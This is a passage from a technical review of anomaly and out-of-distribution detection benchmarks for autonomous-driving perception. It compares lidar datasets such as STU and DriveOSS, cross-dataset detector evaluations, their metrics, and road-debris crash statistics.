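| RbA | 66.38 | 100.0 | 0.81 | 24.0 | 20.02 | 2.69 | 57 |
| MaxLogit | 84.53 | 81.49 | 0.95 | 26.1 | 21.71 | 1.77 | 89 |
| Void classifier | 85.99 | 78.60 | 3.92 | 17.6 | 14.89 | 6.91 | 18 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.74 | 58.05 | 5.17 | 16.8 | 14.16 | 8.81 | 12 |

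All columns except the last are percentages on the test set. The last is calculated from the published recall and recognition quality (the second factor in PQ).

Anomalous points are so rare that a detector with an AUROC of 86.74 can still produce mostly false alarms. In a scan of 100,000 points, 50 of them anomalous, the deep ensemble would flag 58% of the ordinary points (about 58,000) in order to catch 95% of the anomalous ones (about 48). Only about one in 1,200 flagged points would be anomalous.

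These round numbers are close to the real ones. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports that STU's validation set has 193.9 million scored points in 1,960 scans, and that 87,499 of those points are anomalous. An average scan therefore has about 99,000 scored points, of which about 45 are anomalous.

No developer would run a car at that threshold. AP covers all thresholds, and the best 2025 baseline's AP of 5.17% means that about 19 in 20 flagged points are wrong on average. That baseline was therefore far from usable at any setting.

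RbA's FPR95 of 100% means it has to flag every point to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. This is probably because more than 5% of the anomalous points share the lowest possible score with ordinary points, so no threshold can separate them.

The two object measures, UQ and PQ, rank the methods very differently. MaxLogit has the highest UQ and finds more objects than any other baseline, but it reports about 89 false objects for each real one. The deep ensemble finds fewer objects but has the best PQ. It is also slow, taking 287 milliseconds on nuScenes scans if its three models run in parallel and 861 if they run in turn, according to Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*.

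The deep ensemble's AP falls with distance, from 8.49% at 10 to 20 metres to 3.42% at 20 to 30 metres and 0.03% at 40 to 50 metres. Part of this fall comes from how AP is calculated, because distant objects return fewer points and AP drops when positives become rarer. AP is also higher in sequences with large objects (14.35%) than in those with small ones (2.50%).

Nekrasov and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to overconfidence. In one scan, the model classifies a chair on the road as "other-vehicle" with high certainty, so a method that relies on uncertainty would miss it.

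### LIDO and the rise in STU scores

Mosco and colleagues propose LIDO, a method that trains a lidar model so that anomalies stand out in its internal features. It needs no examples of anomalies and produces two scores for each point.

For the first, LIDO keeps a prototype for each known class, which is an average feature vector, and pulls the points of that class towards it. A point scores high if it resembles no prototype and its class is uncertain. For the second, training makes the feature vectors of known classes long, so a short vector f suggests something unknown:

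s₂ = max(0, 1 − |f|² / r), with r = 5

A vector with a squared length of 1 scores 0.8, and one with a squared length of 5 or more scores 0. The final score is the average of the two scores. On the validation set, the second score alone has an FPR95 of 100%, which supports the explanation by ties, since every long vector scores exactly 0. The final score has an FPR95 of 34.9%.

| Method | AP, validation | AP, test | FPR95, validation | FPR95, test |
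|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6.94 | 5.17 | 37.34 | 58.05 |
| LIDO | 27.53 | 14.99 | 34.86 | 34.29 |
| NDP | 74.24 | 61.31 | 1.43 | 3.30 |

LIDO nearly triples the ensemble's AP on the test set. It was trained only on SemanticKITTI, whose lidar has 64 beams, and Mosco and colleagues consider the change to STU's sensor a severe handicap. Results from Nekrasov and colleagues also suggest that the difference between the two datasets is substantial, although they had called it small. Adding other recordings from STU's type of sensor to the training data raised their model's PQ for known classes on ordinary STU scenes from 42.8% to 52.7%. Mosco and colleagues also consider STU's scenes simple and its anomalies few, and they built additional test sets by inserting synthetic objects into existing scans.

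Other methods create artificial anomalies for training. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduced one such method, REL. Its FPR95 on the validation set is 11.60%, far below LIDO's, but its AP is only 10.68%. FPR95 depends on the anomalous points that a model ranks lowest, while AP mostly reflects the top of the ranking, so a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

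NDP, the method in the last row of the table, comes from Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Its artificial anomalies are bumps in the road. The method works as follows:

1. Pick a random patch of road in a training scan and cover it with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern common in computer graphics.
2. Raise the points where the noise is strongest, keep the largest connected lump and label it as an anomaly.
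3. Train the model to separate lumps from ordinary points. Treat the ignored objects in the training data as probable anomalies, with a target of 0.9 instead of 1.
4. Multiply the anomaly score by a learned weight that corrects for the model's habit of being more confident about common classes.

Most of the gain seems to come from the bumps. Validation AP is 2.09% with only the ignored objects as examples of anomalies, and 67.10% with only the bumps. Removing the learned weight from the full method lowers AP from 74.24% to 58.69%.

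NDP's training also resembles the test. Nearly every STU anomaly is a compact object standing on a road, and the raised lumps of road points used in training are crude versions of such objects. Detecting these shapes is useful for braking, because a car should avoid anything that sticks up from its lane. However, NDP's results on STU are weaker evidence that it would detect a flat strip of tyre or a cable hanging across the street.

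Detecting whole objects remains harder than flagging individual points. On the test set, NDP finds 25.6% of the objects, slightly fewer than MaxLogit, but it reports only about 1.5 false objects for each real one, compared with MaxLogit's 89. That raises PQ to 24.99%, while UQ, at 20.44%, is a little below MaxLogit's. NDP probably flags some of the points on some of the objects it misses. Li, Xiang and colleagues say that it draws boundaries imprecisely, and an object with only half of its points flagged can easily fail the IoU test.

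At the 95% threshold, NDP still flags about 3,300 ordinary points in a scan of 100,000. To reduce these false alarms, a detector for small obstacles would have to catch fewer points per object. That may be acceptable, since a car doesn't need to detect 95% of an object's points to notice the object.

AP has since risen further. In *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report 89.00% for a method called COVAL and 85.13% for their own SRR, apparently on the validation set. SRR learns to reconstruct the features of normal scenes and flags points where the reconstruction fails in an unusual way. It also uses up to four earlier scans to give a more stable score to an object that looks suspicious in several consecutive scans. Jiang and colleagues claim the best validation result for RGDB, which combines SRR with a segmentation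 branch.

These figures are not directly comparable with test scores. LIDO's AP falls by almost half from validation to test, and NDP's falls by 13 points. The validation set has 19 sequences with public labels, and researchers use it to choose between versions of their methods.

### DriveOSS adds bad weather and known classes

All of STU's scenes were recorded in clear daytime conditions, and its labels don't distinguish a car from a wall. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limitations with 12,661 lidar frames from 52 sequences. The recording car had a 128-beam lidar and six cameras. Nineteen sequences show ordinary traffic and are used for training and for measuring accuracy on known classes. The other 33 contain unknown objects, some placed by the team on or beside the road and some already there.

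In the scenes with unknown objects, annotators also labelled all 19 known classes, including car, person, road and vegetation. This lets testers check whether a model that looks for unknown objects still recognises the known ones.

The unknown objects include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, shopping carts, mobile bins and fallen signs. Yan and colleagues label anything outside the 19 classes as an outlier if it is on or right next to the drivable surface. They put a bin at the far side of the pavement in the ignored "other-object" class instead. This rule is practical for annotators and roughly limits unknowns to objects a car might hit. But it is looser than STU's rule, because the models also train on SemanticKITTI, which contains bins without a usable label. For such objects, Nekrasov and colleagues' complaint about CODA would also apply to DriveOSS.

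| Condition | Test sequences | Test frames | Anomalous points per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | 1,766 | 502 |
| Night | 2 | 357 | 120 |
| Cloudy | 2 | 666 | 107 |
| Rain | 2 | 618 | 108 |
| Snow | 2 | 352 | 255 |

The clear scenes contain 77% of all anomalous test points, so an overall score is a poor measure of performance in rain or snow. Separate scores would rest on only two sequences per condition, which is little data but enough to detect a method that fails completely in snow.

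LIDO has the best AUROC (91.70%) and the lowest FPR95 (32.66%) on the DriveOSS test set, but its AP is only 4.44%, compared with 14.99% on STU's test set. Mask4Former-3D with RbA has the highest AP, 12.57%, but its FPR95 is 100%. It ranks some anomalous points very high and others very low, which makes it of little use for driving, where every obstacle has to be detected.

### What open-IoU measures

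AUROC and AP concern the anomaly score alone. To measure what a model does with known and unknown objects together, Yan and colleagues adapted open-IoU from image research. For each method, they find the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous points in the validation scenes. On the test scenes, every point above this threshold becomes an outlier, and every other point keeps the class that the model gave it. For each known class k,

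open-IoU(k) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

A car point that the model rejects as an outlier counts as a false negative for cars, and a chair point that it labels "car" counts as a false positive. Ordinary IoU would ignore the chair point.

Suppose a scene has 1,000 car points. The model labels 900 of them correctly and also labels 100 points of other known classes as car. Ordinary IoU is 900/(900 + 100 + 100) = 82%. If the anomaly threshold then rejects 300 of the 900 correct points and the model labels 50 points of a chair as car, open-IoU is 600/(600 + 150 + 400) = 52%.

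The loss in the benchmark is about this large. On the test scenes, LIDO's IoU drops from 68.2% to 38.8% for cars and from 40.99% to 22.98% on average over the 19 classes. That 22.98% is still the best open-IoU of all methods tested.

Yan and colleagues report the IoU of the outlier class separately, and LIDO's is 1.07%. This low score follows almost entirely from the threshold, which is set for 95% recall. At that recall, LIDO wrongly flags 33% of normal points (its FPR95). The test scenes have about 300 anomalous points per frame. If a frame has 100,000 scored points, LIDO correctly flags 285 of the 300 and wrongly flags about 32,600 others, for an IoU of 0.9%. A stricter threshold would miss more anomalous points but could still give a much higher outlier IoU.

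### Known classes also suffer on new routes

The models also recognise known classes less well in the test scenes, even when scoring excludes unknown objects and applies no anomaly threshold. The table shows ordinary mean IoU in percent.

| Model | Sensors | Ordinary scenes | Validation scenes with unknown objects | Test scenes with unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former | Lidar | 43.3 | 34.9 | 29.6 |
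| LCPS-lidar | Lidar | 51.9 | 40.6 | 33.8 |
| Mask4Former-3D | Lidar | 35.0 | 45.7 | 31.1 |
| LIDO | Lidar | 58.4 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| LCPS | Both | 54.1 | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| Mask4Former-3D with camera branch | Both | 48.4 | 31.6 | 28.5 |

The models' scores fall by 3.9 to 20.1 points between the first and last columns. This drop cannot be attributed to the unknown objects alone. Yan and colleagues recorded the scenes with unknown objects on different routes from the ordinary ones, so that models could not exploit familiar backgrounds. The weather also differs, with clear conditions in 71% of the ordinary frames in the comparison but only 47% of the test frames.

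Mask4Former-3D's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of scenes. It rises by almost 11 points from the ordinary scenes to the validation scenes with unknown objects, then falls by almost 15 points in the test scenes, which also contain unknown objects. Adding a few objects such as chairs and boxes is unlikely to explain both changes.

Neither dataset includes a control drive of the same street without the object. A team that has already closed off a street to stage an object could easily record one, and comparing the two drives would show how much the object itself changes the model's output.

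### Do cameras help to find unknown objects?

Camera images probably help with detecting distant objects, since a suitcase 40 metres away may return a handful of lidar points but cover hundreds of pixels. As a control, Nekrasov and colleagues ran camera-only methods on STU's front camera and scored the lidar points in its field of view. RbA reached an AP of 37.12% on the validation set, compared with 1.64% for the lidar version. The two figures come from different models and different sets of points, so the true gap is uncertain. The camera methods also had many false alarms, with an FPR95 between 62% and 78%.

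ReinSeg, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds STU's eight cameras to LIDO. It divides the ground around the car into 25-centimetre squares and lets each occupied square look up relevant parts of the images. The result may change a point's lidar features by at most 10% of their length, so that LIDO's scoring still works. Zhang and colleagues report that AP rises from 27.54% to 35.67%, while FPR95 falls from 34.85% to 10.61%. Their control experiments show where the improvement comes from:

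| Version, on STU's validation set | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 27.54 | 34.85 |
| LIDO adapted to STU's ordinary scenes, no images | 30.02 | 12.87 |
| Same, with the extra network layers but no images | 32.99 | 11.58 |
| Same, with fixed learned values in place of images | 33.48 | 10.71 |
| ReinSeg with real images | 35.67 | 10.61 |

Nearly all of the drop in FPR95 comes from adapting LIDO to STU's lidar and streets, which also supports Mosco and colleagues' view that the change of sensor matters. Using the camera images instead of fixed values with no information about the scene raises AP by about 2 points. Replacing the correct images with ones from a different place on the same drive lowers AP by only 0.7 points. The method's tolerance of blacked-out cameras is a safety advantage, as Zhang and colleagues say, but it also suggests that the model gets rather little from the cameras.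 Their comparison omits NDP, which has twice the AP on the same validation set with lidar alone.

Adding camera data sometimes worsens results on DriveOSS. A camera branch raises Mask4Former-3D's accuracy on known classes by 13.5 points in ordinary scenes but lowers it by 2.7 points in the test scenes. Its AUROC for unknown objects falls with all five anomaly scores that Yan and colleagues tried, including a drop of 23.5 points with the energy score. With LCPS, a model designed for both sensors, AUROC rises with three scores and falls slightly with two.

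Yan and colleagues suggest that camera features make a model more sensitive to changes in the surroundings, which fits the results on known classes. A simpler limitation is that both fusion models use only the front camera, although the car has six cameras and the lidar scans in every direction. Most of each scan therefore has no matching image, which makes the experiment a weak test of what a full set of cameras could add.

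### How far staged objects stand in for real ones

Placing objects on the road avoids the selection bias of CODA and OpenAD, because no search method or language model has to find the object first. The team knows what it placed and where, even if every existing detector would miss it. The laser returns and shadows are real, unlike those of pasted objects. The car records the same object at many distances as it approaches, so a tester can see how close the car gets before a model detects the object.

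Placing objects on real roads limits which objects can be used. Safety rules favour things that one person can carry and quickly remove when a vehicle approaches, which excludes fallen trees, concrete blocks, overturned trucks and live animals. The rules also favour household goods, so chairs and buckets probably make up a larger share of STU than of the debris on a motorway. A high score is evidence that a method can find compact, stationary objects that it wasn't trained on. It is a poor measure of how often a car would miss an obstacle in traffic, because researchers chose how often each object appears.

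STU's 51 test sequences also come from only six streets, so a method that copes well with those road surfaces has an advantage throughout. In staged scenes, the car never exceeded 50 km/h and spotters kept the road clear of moving traffic. These scenes therefore don't test faster driving on a busy road, where a lost ladder may come into view only when the car in front swerves around it.

Hours of ordinary driving without anomalies would measure false alarms far better than short staged sequences. A car may drive for days without encountering a ladder, and a model that correctly identifies every staged object could still make the car brake for wet leaves several times an hour. Jiang and colleagues partly address this by comparing false positives in scenes with no anomalies, where their reconstruction method produces fewer than the segmentation branch.

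Of STU's 70 sequences, 68 contain staged anomalies and two contain naturally occurring ones. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, says that including both kinds gives STU a better balance between coverage and realism, but two natural sequences are too few to show whether models do worse on objects that nobody placed. DriveOSS might have enough found objects for that comparison, but its benchmark tables group them with staged objects in a single outlier class.

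## How benchmarks modelled on image classification differ

STU and DriveOSS required placing objects on a road and recording them. A cross-dataset benchmark avoids that work by taking its unknown objects from existing labelled photographs. The idea comes from image classification, where a model gives each picture one label. It fits object detection less well, because a detector may return several boxes for a picture, or none.

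### The classification recipe

The usual test of OOD detection for image classifiers has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one image collection, such as CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes.
2. Choose other collections that don't contain those classes. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, distinguishes near-OOD collections with similar but unseen classes, such as CIFAR-100, from far-OOD ones, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST.
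3. Give every test image from both sides an OOD score.
4. Calculate AUROC and FPR95 from the scores.

Benchmarks modelled on image classification give each image exactly one score, so no image can drop out of the calculation. An object's position hardly matters, since one object usually dominates the picture. Street scenes rarely have a single dominant object, but *UNI-OOD* (2026) reports that most methods that score whole images with vision-language models still assume one.

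### The split for object detectors

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapted this test for object detectors. One version takes its ID images from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes such as person, chair and cat, and the other takes them from BDD100K. The OOD images come from COCO and OpenImages, another large collection of labelled photographs.

| | Pascal VOC as ID | BDD100K as ID |
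|---|---|---|
| Training images | 16,551 | 69,853 |
| ID test images | 4,952 | 10,000 |
| OOD images from COCO | 930 | 1,880 |
| OOD images from OpenImages | 1,761 | 1,761 |

These benchmarks calculate AUROC and FPR95 without labelled boxes. Each box the detector draws counts as ID or OOD according to the image it is in. This only makes sense if the OOD images contain no objects of an ID class, and Du and colleagues report checking this by hand.

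VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) trains a detector to reject unknown objects without real examples of them. For each known class, it fits a normal distribution to the detector's internal features, draws 10,000 random points from it and keeps the least likely one as an artificial unknown. Training then pushes the energy score, which ORE also uses, below zero for real objects and above zero for artificial unknowns.

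With BDD100K as the in-distribution (ID) data and COCO as the out-of-distribution data, VOS has an FPR95 of 44.3%, compared with 60.1% for the energy score of an ordinary detector. This benchmark treats ID as the positive class, so at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID boxes, VOS also accepts 44.3% of the boxes in the COCO images as known objects.

### ID objects in the OOD images

In FindMeIfYouCan, Montoya and colleagues rechecked the OOD images and found many ID objects that the manual check had missed. They counted 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables (a Pascal VOC class) and 4 with other ID classes. The tables were easy to miss because the labels often name only the cutlery, glasses and food on them.

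If a detector correctly boxes a person in one of these images, the benchmark still counts the box as out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD method therefore scores worse for accepting the box than for rejecting it.

The problem is much smaller in the driving version. Montoya and colleagues removed only images with people from it, 2% of the total, which reduced the COCO part from 1,880 images to 1,873 and the OpenImages part from 1,761 to 1,695. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism, and its journal version (2026) puts the share of ID objects in widely used OOD test sets at up to 13%. The 2% and 13% figures needn't conflict, because the first counts images and the second counts objects, and one image can contain many objects.

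Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, rechecked 474 images that earlier annotators had judged to show none of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes, and found an object from one of those classes in 197.

### Known and unknown objects in separate images

Removing images that contain both known and unknown objects makes the labels consistent, but it leaves OOD images without known objects. This makes the task easier than it would be on a road, where both can appear together.

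This may partly explain the highest scores on this benchmark so far. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM 3, a model that takes a class name and marks every matching object in an image. When a detector labels a box as a car, the method prompts SAM 3 with "car" and counts the box as ID if SAM 3 finds a car in roughly the same place, and as OOD otherwise. With BDD100K as ID, the AUROC is 98.5% on COCO and 98.4% on OpenImages.

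Görnhardt and colleagues also shifted the corners of the detector's boxes at random, by amounts scaled to each box's size. With Pascal VOC as ID and COCO as OOD, AUROC stayed at 97.5% even under the largest shifts. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to badly placed boxes.

The benchmark probably contributes to the result. If a detector falsely detects a cow in a photograph without cows, SAM 3 should find no cow anywhere, so the position of the box hardly matters. On a street with three cars and a ladder that the detector labels as a car, SAM 3 would find cars, and the method would have to check whether one of them was at the ladder's position. Görnhardt and colleagues similarly warn that a very loose overlap limit becomes risky once known and unknown objects can share an image.

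### Images without a single box

Many OOD images contribute nothing to the scores, because the detector finds nothing in them above its confidence threshold. Montoya and colleagues report the share for an ordinary Faster R-CNN and for the version trained with VOS:

| ID dataset | OOD images | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | COCO | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| Pascal VOC | OpenImages | 27.4% | 24.1% |
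| BDD100K | COCO | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 59.2% | 53.7% |

In the driving version, the ordinary detector returns no box for about 1,900 of the 3,641 OOD images, so AUROC and FPR95 cover fewer than half of them. With a different detector, Görnhardt and colleagues found no prediction in 37% to 76% of the OOD images, depending on the pair of datasets. They mention this as a practical advantage, since the part of SAM 3 that searches for objects doesn't have to run on these images.

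A detector trained on road scenes isn't expected to box a plate of salad, and a car would not need it to. But failing to box a large animal could be dangerous on a road. The two cases look the same in the results, because neither adds a box.

Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that generating boxes for unknown objects is not the focus of VOS. Its aim is that any box the detector keeps should contain a known object, and the benchmark suits that aim fairly well. Du and colleagues also report that VOS increases the number of boxes on OOD data by 25%.

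### Near, far and farther objects

FindMeIfYouCan (2025) adds a test of whether the detector located the unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones to the Pascal VOC version and split that version by how similar the unknown objects are to the known classes. The near split includes zebras (similar to horses), laptops (similar to televisions) and bears (similar to dogs), and the far split contains objects that don't resemble any known class.

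The OOD images for BDD100K are called "farther" because their CLIP image features are even less similar to those of the ID images. The six splits contain 7,767 images in total.

An unknown object in these images can have three outcomes. The detector can box it and the OOD method can flag the box as unknown, the box can pass as a known class, or there can be no box that fits. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, Montoya and colleagues measure the first two as shares of all labelled unknown objects, calling them unknown recall (R) and normalised open-set error (nOSE). The share without a fitting box is then

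missed = 1 − R − nOSE

The next table applies this to Faster R-CNN with GEN, an OOD score that measures how evenly the detector spreads its probability over the known classes. All figures except the number of images are percentages.

| Split | Images | AUROC | Boxed and flagged as unknown | Boxed but accepted as known | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 1,174 | 87.4 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 59.6 |
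| OpenImages, near | 908 | 82.8 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 67.2 |
| COCO, far | 938 | 84.5 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 80.3 |
| OpenImages, far | 1,179 | 83.7 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 87.7 |
| COCO, farther | 1,873 | 78.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 |
| OpenImages, farther | 1,695 | 79.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 96.0 |

AUROC is almost the same for objects that resemble the known classes (near) as for those that don't (far), but recall on far objects is less than half as high. In image classification, near classes are usually harder. Here the detector draws boxes around near objects more often, probably because they look like objects it has learned to find, as a zebra looks like a horse. As expected, it also mistakes them for known classes more often.

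The comparison between near and far is fair because the same detector is tested on both. The farther splits use a different detector, trained on BDD100K, so the drop there may come from the training data as well as from the objects.

Results from another detector, RT-DETR, also call for caution. It boxes about 24% of the unknown objects in the near COCO split and 8% in the far split, but 29% in the farther split. Montoya and colleagues started from a version of RT-DETR already trained on COCO, where many of these "unknown" classes have labels. Its results on COCO are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle objects it had never seen.

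### How the rankings change

The next table compares five methods on the driving version, all using Faster R-CNN. ViM combines the class scores with a measure of how far a box's features lie outside their usual range. LaRD compares features from an earlier layer of the detector with those of training objects. "Found" means that an object was boxed and flagged as unknown. All figures are percentages.

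| Method | COCO: AUROC | COCO: found | OpenImages: AUROC | OpenImages: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.4 | 3.0 | 73.3 | 3.4 |
| Highest class probability | 80.0 | 1.9 | 81.2 | 1.7 |
| VOS | 84.8 | 4.7 | 88.1 | 5.6 |
| ViM | 91.4 | 3.9 | 91.6 | 3.3 |
| LaRD | 96.6 | 4.2 | 97.7 | 3.4 |

LaRD has by far the highest AUROC, but VOS finds more unknown objects. On OpenImages, LaRD finds no more unknown objects than the plain energy score does, although its AUROC is 24 points higher.

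The detector limits how many unknown objects can be found, as it does on the lidar benchmarks. For the four methods that use the ordinary detector, the two shares of boxed objects on COCO add up to about 5% of the unknown objects, so even a perfect OOD score could not raise recall above that. VOS retrains the detector and boxes about 6.5%, in line with the increase that Du and colleagues reported. Replacing the detector or lowering its confidence threshold can therefore help more than improving the OOD score, at least where recall is this low.

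Across all their experiments, Montoya and colleagues find moderate correlations (absolute values between 0.56 and 0.70) between the two older metrics and most of the new ones. AUROC therefore gives some indication of how many unknown objects a system finds, but it is a poor guide for choosing between the methods in the table.

Montoya and colleagues find no correlation with unknown precision, the share of flagged boxes that fit a labelled unknown object. For LaRD it is 21% on COCO and 16.5% on OpenImages. The true precision is probably higher, because these photographs, like CODA's scenes, also contain unlabelled objects. They keep AUROC and FPR95 alongside the new metrics partly for this reason.

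### Recognising the photograph instead of the object

A detector trained on BDD100K has seen only road scenes, while COCO and OpenImages consist of all kinds of photographs. An OOD score could separate the two sides by reacting to the style of the image, even if it could not tell a car from a ladder. Researchers have raised similar objections to the classification benchmarks:

- Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argued that treating other datasets as OOD has little practical relevance and that the unknowns should differ in meaning within the same context. They found that training a network on an additional task made it better at detecting such unknowns.
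- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, pointed out that the usual splits reward a model for telling CIFAR's dogs from ImageNet's dogs. When they sorted the images by content instead, existing methods did much worse.
- Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found that OOD methods respond more to a change in the style of images than to new classes, and that recent methods have almost no advantage over older ones on new classes.

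Rozumnyi and colleagues take their 655 OOD images from the same source as the ID images, ImageNet-1k's validation set, where annotators had given them a wrong label. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the ID images, every combination of model and OOD score they tried accepts at least 51% of the OOD images as known. For the best supervised methods, the rate is 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier hand-checked test with images from other sources. The difference in source explains only part of this gap, since 358 of the 655 images show a close relative of an ImageNet-1k class, such as a different breed.

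The results of Montoya and colleagues fit the same suspicion. With Faster R-CNN and COCO's images, AUROC rises from 73.8% in the near split to 96.6% in the farther one for LaRD, and from 59.8% to 89.5% for Mahalanobis distance. Both methods use the detector's features, which may reflect the style of the whole picture. The AUROC of the energy score, which uses only the class scores, drops from 86.5% to 72.4%. This isn't proof, because the detector and the objects also change between these splits.

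A simple control would be to run the BDD100K detector on COCO photographs of cars and buses. If an OOD method also flagged these, it would be reacting to the photograph rather than the object.

### Two ways of choosing the unknown objects

CODA was built differently from a cross-dataset split at nearly every step. The table compares the original CODA with the BDD100K version of Du and colleagues' benchmark.

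| Step | Cross-dataset split | CODA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | A whole image | A road scene, then each object in it |
| Who decides what is unknown | The class lists of two datasets, followed by a manual check for ID objects | Annotators, using SODA10M's class list and their judgement of risk |
| Does the background stay a road? | No, it changes to everyday photographs | Yes |
| Do known and unknown objects share an image? | Not in the OOD images, by rule | Yes, though most known objects have no label |
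| Does danger matter? | No | Yes, although annotators applied the criterion loosely |
| Number of rare items | 3,641 images | 5,937 objects in 1,500 scenes |
| What is a false alarm? | A box in an ID image that the OOD method flags as unknown; the threshold for FPR95 fixes these at 5% | Average recall doesn't count false alarms |

The choice of background matters most. A photograph of a sofa in a living room can test whether an OOD method rejects the label "car", but not whether a detector would notice the sofa on a wet road at 40 metres. It also cannot be used to judge danger, because it shows no path for a vehicle. CODA's annotators could at least ask whether the car would hit the object.

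Neither scheme defines false alarms satisfactorily. The cross-dataset split treats every box in a BDD100K image as correct, so an OOD method is penalised for flagging a box where the detector has mistaken a shadow for a car.

### A ladder on the road, scored twice

Suppose a camera records three cars and a ladder that has fallen onto the road. The detector draws boxes around the cars but not the ladder.

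This image can't be one of the OOD images in the cross-dataset split, because it contains cars. It could only be an ID image, and only if it came from BDD100K. Its three boxes would then count as ID, and an OOD method that accepted them would get a perfect result for this image, with no record of the ladder. FindMeIfYouCan would not record the ladder either, because it also excludes images with cars from its OOD splits.

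CODA's annotators would draw a box around the ladder and leave the cars unlabelled. None of the three predicted boxes fits the ladder, so recall for the image is 0 out of 1. The car boxes don't affect recall.

The difference becomes stranger if a better detector does box the ladder but calls it a truck:

| What happens to the ladder | Cross-dataset split | CODA |
|---|---|---|
| The detector returns no box | Three ID boxes, all correctly accepted | 0 of 1 found |
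| The detector calls it a truck and the OOD method accepts the box | Four ID boxes, all correctly accepted | 1 of 1 found |
| The detector calls it a truck and the OOD method flags the box as unknown | Four ID boxes, one wrongly rejected | 1 of 1 found |

The last outcome would be the most useful to a car, but it scores worst in the cross-dataset split. BDD100K's test images presumably contain few fallen ladders, so this hardly affects the overall score. The example still shows that a system cannot earn credit in this split for finding an unknown object among known ones.

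CODA scores the last two rows the same because it ignores the class name. Its score therefore doesn't show whether the system distinguished the object from a truck. The cross-dataset split was designed to measure only that distinction, though only in other images.

### What split benchmarks do well

Cross-dataset splits are large and take little work to build. The driving version has 13,641 test images, about nine times as many as the original CODA has scenes, and it required no new driving or box annotation. Most of the work is checking the OOD images for ID objects. A research group without a test car can therefore build a split for a new set of classes.

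These benchmarks also allow experiments that CODA doesn't. Montoya and colleagues could vary how similar the unknown objects were to the known ones by choosing the classes, while keeping the detector the same. CODA's rare objects are whatever turned up on the road, so differences in size, distance and number also affect any comparison between cones and dogs.

Taking the unknown objects from a separate dataset also makes them less likely to leak into the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes near-OOD tests in which the data used to fit the OOD method contained the supposedly unknown class. It checked 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD data for signs of this leak. Only one pair, which was hard for other reasons, gave a positive result, and the paper concludes that the usual cross-dataset construction does not cause the problem. Benchmarks that withhold classes from a single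 collection, as the lidar ones do, need more care to avoid it. Pre-training can still expose a model to the unknown classes, as it did for RT-DETR.

The splits are repeatable too, because the images are public and Montoya and colleagues publish the list of those they selected. Results under the same name still vary. With BDD100K as ID and COCO as OOD, Du and colleagues report an AUROC of 86.9% for VOS, while Görnhardt and colleagues list 78.3%. The second figure comes from a different detector, tested on only the first 200 BDD100K images and the first 400 COCO images.

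## Recalls and crash reports: what deployed vehicles failed to detect

Scores on a corner-case dataset matter for safety only if vehicles hit similar objects in traffic. Crash statistics show which objects human drivers hit. For automated vehicles, the best public evidence is the recall filings and investigation reports published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

### Road debris in ordinary traffic

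*The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, estimated that debris played a part in 50,658 police-reported crashes a year (95% confidence interval about 42,000 to 59,000). These crashes injured about 9,805 people a year and killed 125.

Tefft counted a crash as debris-related if a vehicle collided with something that had fallen off another vehicle, hit a loose object in its lane, or crashed after swerving to avoid one. The national databases don't include written descriptions of crashes, so he read the descriptions of 132 possible debris crashes in a more detailed sample. He confirmed 92 of them and used the confirmed shares to correct the national totals.

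In about two thirds of the crashes, the debris came from a vehicle, mostly wheels, tyres and other parts, detached trailers, or cargo such as a sofa or a refrigerator. The rest was mainly fallen trees, branches and rocks. Nekrasov and colleagues cite these statistics as a reason for building STU, and its chairs and ladders are a reasonable stand-in for lost cargo. STU is less representative of crash speeds, because the team staged its objects on quiet roads and drove at up to 50 km/h, while a third of debris crashes happened on Interstate highways, compared with 8% of other crashes.

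Tefft left out live animals and anything in a work zone, so his figures don't cover dogs or most of the cones and barriers that dominate CODA.

Trying to avoid debris can be more dangerous than hitting it. There were 5.9 deaths per 1,000 crashes in which a driver tried to avoid an object, compared with 2.2 per 1,000 in which the vehicle struck an object in its lane. AAA (2016) attributes nearly 37% of the deaths in debris crashes to swerving, although Tefft's rates imply that swerving crashes were only about 15% of the total. The comparison leaves out swerves that ended safely, so it doesn't show that drivers should hit the object, but it suggests that a false alarm that makes a car swerve could be deadly.

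### What a recall filing contains

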